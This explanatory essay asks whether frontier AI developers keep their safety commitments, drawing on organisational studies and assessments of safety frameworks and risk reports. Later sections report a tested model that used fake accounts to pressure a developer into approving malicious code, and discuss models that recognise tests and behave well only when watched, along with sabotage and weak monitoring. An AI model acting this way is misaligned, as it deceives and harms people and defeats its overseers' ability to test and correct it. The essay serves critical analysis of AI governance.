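For someone buying a car, it hardly mattered which explanation was right. If good cars won races, the buyer who trusted the winner got a good car. It matters much more for frontier developers, because the qualities that help a developer survive aren't the same as being safe. A company with a lot of money and talented staff can afford a large safety team and a long model report, as well as the computing power to stay at the frontier. In ten years, somebody may well find that the developers with the most impressive safety practices lasted longest. That could be true even if no investor or customer had read about those practices and the practices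 had prevented no harm.

Another weakness is that these studies inferred legitimacy from directory listings, ties and victories rather than measuring it. This is a long-running complaint about the field. In a popular model that Hannan developed, researchers count how many organisations of a kind exist. When a new kind is rare, each addition makes it more familiar and acceptable, so death rates fall. Once there are many, competition pushes death rates up. In *Relationship between legitimation, competition and organizational death*, Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes (2004) list 71 tests of this model on everything from breweries to labour unions, only eight of which significantly contradict it, though another dozen give it no support. They also acknowledge that no variable captures legitimacy directly, so a falling death rate might reflect another factor that researchers left out.

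According to Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, the sociologist Lynne Zucker objected that nobody had shown a link between the number of organisations and their legitimacy. Carroll and Hannan replied that they didn't need to observe legitimacy directly, and that other sociologists didn't either. Singh and Lumsden suggest that in the semiconductor industry, the benefits of early growth may have come largely from firms learning and copying one another's technical skills, an effect that would be very hard to tell apart from growing legitimacy. The same could easily be true of frontier AI, where companies copy one another's methods and safety frameworks over the same few years.

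The studies show that signs of outside approval go with longer survival in several quite different settings, and that in the better-designed studies the sign came before the organisation closed. This is reasonable evidence for the theory, but it is far too weak to support an estimate of how much longer a well-regarded frontier developer should last. None of the researchers could assign approval at random, which would be a clean test. For example, a government could award charity registration numbers by lottery and see which charities were still open ten years later, though it would also have to separate the effect of prestige from that of tax receipts. Economists have run a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India, but it changed how the auditors were chosen and paid, not the factories' reputations.

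### Pay plans that nobody used

Even if approval prolongs survival, organisations might not have to do much to earn it. Executive pay is a very good case for testing this, because some organisations carried out the practice they promised and others only announced it.

In the 1980s, investors worried that the chief executives of large American companies were looking after themselves instead of their shareholders. Many boards responded by adopting long-term incentive plans, which pay out only if the company meets profit goals over three to six years. A surprising number of these boards never made any awards under the plans, so their chief executives' pay changed little.

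Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied 408 large and medium-sized companies using data from 1982 to 1992. They found that 102 of the 197 plans adopted were never used. Over the two days ending when a company sent the announcement to shareholders, share prices rose 1.85 per cent more than expected for companies of similar riskiness among those that used their plans, and 2.13 per cent more among those that didn't. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, Westphal and Zajac found no difference between the two groups, so investors seem to have rewarded the announcement whether or not the company used the plan.

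The wording of the announcement mattered more than whether the company carried out the plan. About half of the companies said the plan would align managers' interests with shareholders', the fashionable theory at the time. Among companies that never used their plans, those that gave this explanation gained 2.83 per cent, while those that didn't gained 1.37 per cent, too little to be statistically significant. Westphal and Zajac warn against concluding that words matter more than plans, since a company needs a plan before it can explain one. But their earlier work had found that plans with this explanation were no different from plans without it.

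Careful investors could have seen that a company had made no awards, because companies reported any awards in the same document that announced the plan. But investors might reasonably have expected awards the following year, so Westphal and Zajac also measured returns over the next 385 days, long enough to include the next year's document. The companies with unused plans were still about 2 per cent ahead.

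This goes further than the theory's prediction that unseen breaches go unpunished. The failure to use the plans was disclosed in a document that every shareholder received, and it still appears to have brought no penalty. These shareholders also had their own money at stake. A hospital or bank that buys access to an AI model has much less reason to check a safeguard against biological weapons, because if the safeguard fails, most of the people harmed will not be its own patients or customers.

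Empty plans also seem to have helped companies avoid more serious reforms. Many large investors wanted companies to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair, because the chair is supposed to supervise the chief executive. Westphal and Zajac's estimates imply that in the years after a company adopted a plan it never used, its odds of separating the two jobs were less than half those of a company with no plan. Companies with unused plans also added fewer outsiders to their boards. The plans appear to have weakened the pressure that large institutional investors normally apply for such changes.

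If this carries over to AI, a safety framework that reassures lawmakers without changing anything could leave the public worse off than having no framework, because it might delay an effective law.

However, domineering chief executives could also explain the missing reforms, because they can stop a board from using a pay plan and from appointing a separate chair. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for each board's initial independence, but their measures, such as the share of directors appointed after the chief executive, can't fully capture who ran the company. Companies that did use their plans were even less likely to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, which might be sensible if shareholders had got what they wanted another way.

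Westphal and Zajac also mention a 1992 study by Gaver and colleagues that found no significant market reaction to such plans. And share prices don't measure survival. The companies came from the Forbes and Fortune lists, and a 2 per cent gain doesn't show whether a company would have failed without it.

### Chemicals and lead directors

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer comparison than pay plans, because it dealt with dangerous technology. American chemical companies set it up through their trade association in the late 1980s. A leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public distrusted the whole industry. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and communication with their neighbours. During its first decade, the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalties for members that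 did nothing.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using the toxic-release figures that American law requires plants to report. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members, after allowing for differences such as size. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use the programme's good reputation to protect themselves, and that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

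This study measures something close to actual harm, which Westphal and Zajac's does not. But unlike theirs, it doesn't measure whether anyone approved, so it can't show that membership won companies approval despite their slower improvement. Nor does it show that joining made any company pollute more. Companies with the worst problems may have had the most reason to join and the most difficulty cleaning up, and they might have improved even more slowly without the programme.

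The joint pledges that frontier developers have signed look a lot like Responsible Care in its early years. Competitors agree on principles, each carries them out in its own way, and the main penalty for failure is embarrassment. The chemical companies were easier to hold to account in one respect, because anyone could look up how many tonnes of a chemical a plant had released. There are no such figures for the risk that a model will help somebody build a weapon.

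Companies may adopt a practice as a gesture even when it is compulsory, so a mandate may not solve the problem of unreliable voluntary promises. In *Is regulatory adoption ceremonial?*, Shi and Connelly (2018) studied lead directors, who head a board's independent members and are supposed to provide a counterweight to the chief executive. The New York Stock Exchange required its companies to have one, and NASDAQ did not. They found that the New York companies were more likely to have appointed a lead director as a gesture, and that their lead directors were less effective.

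Requiring lead directors may still do some good. Companies that appoint one voluntarily mostly want one, but a rule also brings in reluctant companies, so the average quality falls even if every director helps. A New York-listed company with an ineffective lead director might otherwise have had none. The two exchanges also attract different sorts of company, so the comparison is imperfect.

Shi and Connelly found that the token appointments fooled transient institutional investors, which trade in and out of companies quickly. Dedicated institutional investors, which hold large stakes for a long time, were not fooled and sold their shares in companies that made them. This conflicts somewhat with Westphal and Zajac, who found that unused pay plans raised share prices whether a company had many institutional shareholders or few. But Westphal and Zajac put pension funds, banks and mutual funds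 into one category. Shi and Connelly's distinction suggests that an investor's reaction depends on whether it expects to hold the shares long enough for the difference between form and substance to show.

Symbolic gestures may persuade other audiences too. American courts have often accepted the existence of a company's compliance procedures as a sign that it complied.

### When companies follow through

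The evidence so far makes public commitments look like an easy way to win approval. But some companies keep their commitments, and a few researchers have tried to identify which ones.

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that find, report and fix their own violations. A plant that accepts this offer presents itself as able to police itself. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined what such plants did afterwards, among industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

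The plants were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had come forward without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

The finding about surveillance fits the theory's account of secrecy, since frequent inspections raise the chance of exposure. It may also help explain why Responsible Care did so poorly, since the programme itself had nobody to check members' compliance. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's good intentions but can't replace traditional enforcement.

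The finding about threats is harder to interpret. Short and Toffel think that an explicit threat can undermine a company's own motivation to behave well. Plants that come forward unprompted may also have been more conscientious from the start, just as companies that choose to have a lead director differ from those required to have one. Either way, a promise made freely is better evidence about a company than one made under pressure. The first few AI safety frameworks are therefore probably better evidence about their developers than later ones, which were written when competitors already had frameworks and laws were on the way.

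The plants with poor records most needed to police themselves but were the least likely to do it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that pledges will reform the worst offenders.

Nuclear power and aviation, though dangerous, did not have to rely on promises of this kind. They have licences, inspectors and a long record of accidents to learn from, which makes them an awkward model for AI.

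### Can talk bind the talker?

A company that makes a promise for show may find it harder to ignore than it expected. Meyer and Rowan suggested this in 1977, and researchers have since observed it inside organisations.

Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a formal, supposedly objective method for dividing up its budget. Its senior officials kept making the decisions as they always had. But to appear to use the method, they needed people with the right training, and the people they hired believed in it. As these new hires gained influence, the agency started actually using the method.

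Pressure can also come from outside. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied the Equator Principles, standards that a group of large banks adopted in 2003 to judge the social and environmental effects of projects such as dams and pipelines. Critics suspected that the banks were mostly protecting their image. But the banks' public talk about their responsibilities gave campaigners a standard to hold them to, and the banks found it increasingly difficult to back away from what they had said, a process Haack and colleagues call moral entrapment.

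Both are single-case studies, so they can show that talk sometimes turns into practice but not how often. Researchers are also more likely to write about an empty policy that later changed practice than about one that stayed empty.

Westphal and Zajac studied a large group of companies and found that no unused pay plan later came into use. Every company that made awards under its plan made them when it adopted the plan. If announcing a plan reliably committed a company to carrying it out, at least a few of the 102 companies with unused plans should have started using them during the years the study covered.

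The difference may lie in who had a stake in the promise. Nobody's job depended on the pay plan being used, and the chief executive, who had the most power over it, usually had good reason not to use it. Investors had stopped asking for more. By contrast, the government agency had employees whose careers were tied to the policy, and the banks had campaigners who read their statements closely and complained.

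Frontier developers have both kinds of people. Their staff write safety frameworks, run tests and build safeguards, and outside researchers compare what the developers publish with what they do. Anthropic claims that its own policy pushed it to build better filters, which is at least what one would expect in such a company. But the agency's newcomers succeeded because they rose to positions where they controlled spending. A safety team that can write a policy but cannot delay a product launch is in a much weaker position, and its members may leave before they gain more authority.

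## Do frontier developers do what their safety commitments say?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. This promise is easy to check, since anyone can look for the document on a company's website. Twelve companies published one, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six others that signed and did not, including Mistral, the best-known French developer, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

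Most safety promises are harder to check. Outsiders can't see how a company protects its models from theft, or attend the meetings where a safety team asks to delay a launch. Researchers have tried to grade the companies, mostly by reading what they publish.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. Their promises included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labeling AI-generated images and audio, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

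In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers independently searched what the company itself had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each item where they found enough evidence. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

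The companies scored 53.3 per cent on average. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The higher figure must be wrong, because with 11 zeros and no company scoring above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 20.8 per cent.

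Of the 16 companies, only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. To get it, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway because it helps sell the models.

A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company that guards its weights well has a decent reason not to explain how. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Labelling AI-generated content got the highest average score, 92.2 per cent, partly because half of the companies made no image or audio models and so had nothing to label. Meta got its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations,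 even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The 53 per cent is therefore the share of items for which a diligent outsider could find evidence, and companies might have carried out more or fewer. Wang and colleagues see this as a flaw in the commitments themselves, because nobody set up a way to monitor them.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. This fits the idea that early volunteers mean their promises more than those who join later. However, the commitments also suited the first group better, since some of the later companies mostly don't develop models and so had few weights to protect.

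### What the frameworks promise

A company can also keep its safety commitments by promising very little. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8.

SaferAI describes these criteria as aspirational, so a low mark partly reflects how new the field is. But it also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, triple the median, if it copied the best provision on each criterion that any of the 12 frameworks already contains.

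SaferAI gave lower marks to wording such as "may consider" than to "will". Wording also affects how large the gap between policy and practice appears, because a company can't break a promise to consider something. A developer with a vague framework could therefore have a perfect compliance record and look better than one that occasionally falls short of a strict framework.

Strict promises can also be easy to make. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42 of Abu Dhabi, for example, promised annual external audits and came third overall. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about that score.

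SaferAI read only the frameworks, so it could not reward a company for good practices it hadn't written down or penalise one for ignoring its own rules. It does mention that xAI appears to have ignored its own rules. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, despite having committed in its framework to share its test results. On tests of hacking ability, Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds that xAI had included in a draft of the framework. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds.

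### A campaigner's report card

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety tests of the models, lawsuits, reports of retaliation against whistleblowers, and military contracts, as well as documents. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and sent them a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

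Anthropic got the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, although the report gives OpenAI a C+ in one place because it was so close to the boundary. Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Two years after the Seoul summit, Z.ai and Mistral still had no safety framework.

The three assessments give the best-known American developers these scores:

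| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House items with public evidence | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*: framework score | Future of Life Institute: overall score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

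All three assessments rely heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that publishes a lot will tend to do well on all of them. This weakens the evidence from their similar rankings that Anthropic and OpenAI keep more of their promises. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic, for example, got a B+ and a D+. This gap is consistent with companies finding it easier to describe safety than to achieve it. However, nobody yet knows how to guarantee control over such systems, so the low grades may reflect the state of the science as much as the companies themselves.

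One of the index's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' reassuring messages don't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It also finds gaps between written policies and practice at other companies. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its staff had been using it widely for some time. That probably broke no promise, but the outside testing did little to protect against risks from use inside the company.

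According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers are prominent people with serious worries about advanced AI. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or not responding to it. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

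These are only two of 37 indicators, and the institute publishes its evidence and questions. But the reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and a less worried panel might have given a B on the same evidence. The index is more useful for its specific claims than for its grades. One claim is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, which anyone can check by comparing their old and new frameworks.

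### How the pledges to pause changed

Anthropic's pledge is the easiest to trace over time because the company publishes its old versions. In its first policy, as Williams and Freund summarise it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. By May 2025, Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, which its chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve. If none were good enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security. Anthropic was firmer about training. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed the security standard in ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, the company committed that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

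Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk reliably low are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving models capable enough to take over or dramatically speed up AI research:

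- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation that most worries people who want a pause. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

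Anthropic's main reason is the risk of falling behind less careful competitors. It adds that it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company can't build some of the safeguards alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make complying easy, but decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

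Anthropic acknowledges that it had not yet faced a situation in which pausing would mean falling behind less careful companies. It withdrew its promise to pause before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely still see this as a broken commitment, and that some now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

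In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI pledged to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Its leadership also has the final say on all decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

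In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the second version, it argued that its measures would protect society only if other companies took similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers says Google DeepMind has now effectively voided the earlier pledge.

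*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the second and third versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The third version covers more dangers, including manipulation and AI that resists control, but it is harder to tell what would count as breaking it. The company had said that it "will" update its safety arguments after further testing, and now says that it "may". It had defined one threshold as an AI that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, and now refers only to "historical rates". It replaced the three named internal councils that would oversee decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model by showing that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models.

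In its February 2025 safety framework, Meta said it would stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce. A model met that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Presumably Meta reasoned that a model adds little danger if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta had since retreated from its pause commitments, though their index doesn't give Meta's reasons. They also complained that Meta doesn't disclose its thresholds and gives its board no stated power over deployment.

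All four companies have therefore made their safeguards depend in some way on what competitors do. Each can defend this on its own terms, but relative standards can slip a long way through small changes. As a hypothetical example, suppose a standard allows each new model to be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. After six releases at that limit, the riskiest model would be 77 per cent riskier than the riskiest one at the start. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this build-up.

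In principle, conditional promises could also lead companies to pause, if enough of them agreed to stop together. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. No company has offered to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that every such offer requires several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

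A company can close a gap between its policy and its practice either by keeping its promise or by rewriting it, and anyone who compares the company only with its current policy will miss the rewrite. Anthropic gave a small example in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported four lapses. In one, it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the deadline to six months, with Anthropic explaining that rushing made the tests worse, which is quite plausible. In a more serious lapse, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have made the model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

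### Who is supposed to answer for harm?

If a company broke an important promise, it would often be unclear who should answer for it. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use language to give themselves authority and assign responsibility to others, drawing on 75 of their public documents, from policy updates to opinion pieces.

The study found that the companies spread responsibility widely. Google describes AI developers as the front line against people who misuse AI, but it also asks governments for guidance and expects users to follow its rules and not to trust the technology too much. Anthropic invites researchers and policy experts to help because it can't do the work alone. These are mostly duties to prevent harm. The documents are much less clear about who would face consequences after harm happened. Google, for instance, urges governments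 to be cautious about changing AI liability law.

The companies also present themselves as the natural choice to be in charge. OpenAI argued in its charter that advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough to influence how AI affects society, so it had to be at the cutting edge of the technology. When it set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical decisions, it made its own chief executive a member. The companies do ask for regulation, but Anthropic, for example, wants it to be as "surgical" as possible.

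De and colleagues also observe that the companies describe safety as continually evolving. OpenAI writes that it can learn only so much in a laboratory and can't predict every way people will abuse its models. This is true, and it is a good reason to release models gradually. It also lets the company treat anything that goes wrong as a lesson rather than as a failure to do what it promised.

This kind of study depends a lot on interpretation. De and colleagues approach the companies as critics and warn other researchers against lending legitimacy to corporate ideas of safety. They didn't compare the companies' words with their conduct. Some documents also don't fit the pattern very well. Google, for example, writes that leaving decisions about some uses of AI to companies would be undemocratic.

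SaferAI found something similar by a different method. Most of the 12 frameworks include a reasonably clear procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but very few give anyone independent of that decision the job of challenging it. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audits of their risk management.

### One rule, two readings

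Even a fairly specific rule can leave room for argument. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. The group argued that a model at this level needed misalignment safeguards, which protect against the model deceiving its operators or sabotaging their work. OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. The group said OpenAI had also broken the law, because California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

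OpenAI denied this and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

The two sides mostly agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what it had promised. OpenAI's reading of its promise makes some sense, because a model that can't pursue a plan for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything, so safeguards against sabotage would achieve less. OpenAI also explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, which makes it less likely that it was trying to hide a breach.

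On the other hand, if the rule didn't say what OpenAI meant, OpenAI could have corrected the text before the release. Instead, it interpreted the rule itself while wanting to launch the model, and chose the reading that let it go ahead. That reading depended on OpenAI's own judgment about autonomy, which is difficult to measure. Even a company acting in good faith will find it hard to be impartial in that position.

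A court might eventually settle such a question. California can impose fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Until someone with authority decides, OpenAI and its critics can disagree about whether this release broke its promise. xAI's failure to publish a model report for Grok 4 is a much clearer lapse, because it takes no interpretation to see that the report was missing.

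### When a framework changed what a company did

Anthropic's stricter safeguards are the best documented case of a safety framework affecting a developer's conduct. Anthropic adopted them mainly because its 2025 policy required it to treat a new model as having crossed each danger threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

This rule mattered because the tests for biological weapons gave unclear results. If the policy had required safeguards only once danger was proven, Anthropic could have carried on as before. Anthropic says it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. These included the filters that it says it improved to comply with its policy. The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

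In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, meaning roughly those who have or can request access to the systems that handle the model's weights. It argued that for biological weapons, the main danger was many users getting around the filters, and that theft by a handful of employees would add little. That may well be right, but an outsider who heard only that Anthropic had met its security standard wouldn't know that the company had just narrowed it.

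The framework's contribution is also hard to judge. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its policy worked. Some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, so Anthropic might have built its own without the policy, though perhaps later or less well. The policy did not stop Anthropic from training or selling a model in this case. Anthropic says it could add the safeguards at reasonable cost, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have kept a very expensive promise.

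Anthropic has also held back a model, which is more expensive. In the first half of 2026, its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and could write programs to exploit them. The Future of Life Institute cites Mythos as an example of a system that its developer judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions.

Anthropic seems to have been more careful with Mythos than its written commitments required, so this is probably not another success for the framework. The danger thresholds in its current policy concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and the automation of research. None of them is specifically about hacking. A study that only checked whether the company kept its promises would have missed this extra care.

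## Can outsiders tell a safe developer from one that only looks safe?

Checking whether a company kept its promises can overlook both danger and care. It can't reveal a means–ends gap, where a developer carries out its safety practices but they don't make its models safe, because that developer may have kept every promise. To find the gap, someone has to examine the evidence behind the claim that the models are safe.

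### A second opinion on Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, which is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the first report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating by claiming that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious things without the company noticing. It also claims that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects everything a model does. Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most disasters if a model turns out to be misaligned, though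 it is less confident of this if the misalignment is both pervasive and unknown.

The non-profit evaluator METR published its opinion of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

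If METR is right, a careless developer whose models had the same abilities as Anthropic's would have had much of the same protection, so outsiders can learn little from a low risk rating about whether a developer is careful. Similarly, a shop with a cheap lock and ten pounds in the till has a low risk of a large theft. The owner would be right to report a low risk but wrong to credit the lock, and that mistake starts to matter when there is more money in the till.

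The protection is also shrinking. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has the same difficulty because, as ai.rud.is notes, its best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to show how much further their abilities go.

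Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read all 186 pages of the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

The review has its own limits. Its three authors describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's report, so they judged an argument and did not test models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

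Anthropic has also been wrong about whether its safeguards were working. In the August report, it disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Those classifiers are the best evidence that a safety framework has changed a developer's conduct. Anthropic seems to have sincerely believed that they were fully in place, and it would have told anyone who asked that they were.

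### Models that notice the test

A developer learns how a model behaves mostly by testing it, and a capable model may recognise a test. METR (2026) warned in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report that this could weaken the results of alignment tests. If a model behaves well whenever it thinks it is being watched, good test results show little about how it behaves otherwise. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the limitations of its August report.

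A recent case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 when the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or had realised they were being tested. Both explanations predict the same good results, though they have very different implications for safety.

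Volkswagen's diesel cars posed the same problem, because their software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution while the tests lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but a developer could accidentally train a model to behave better in tests than in ordinary use by rewarding it for behaving well in situations that resemble tests. Researchers discovered Volkswagen's cheating by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them. The equivalent for AI is to study what models do in ordinary use, which requires access to records that only the developer has.

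Companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models behave better or only taught them to do well on those tests. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, raises this worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra also thinks that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. On this view, it is too early to call in auditors, because they would have nothing definite to audit.

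### Following the rules into disaster

Even a company that investigates every strange result can gradually get used to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, and called it the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they stop seeing it as a breach. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare frontier developers with the organisations behind three well-documented disasters and argue that the developers are prone to the same process.

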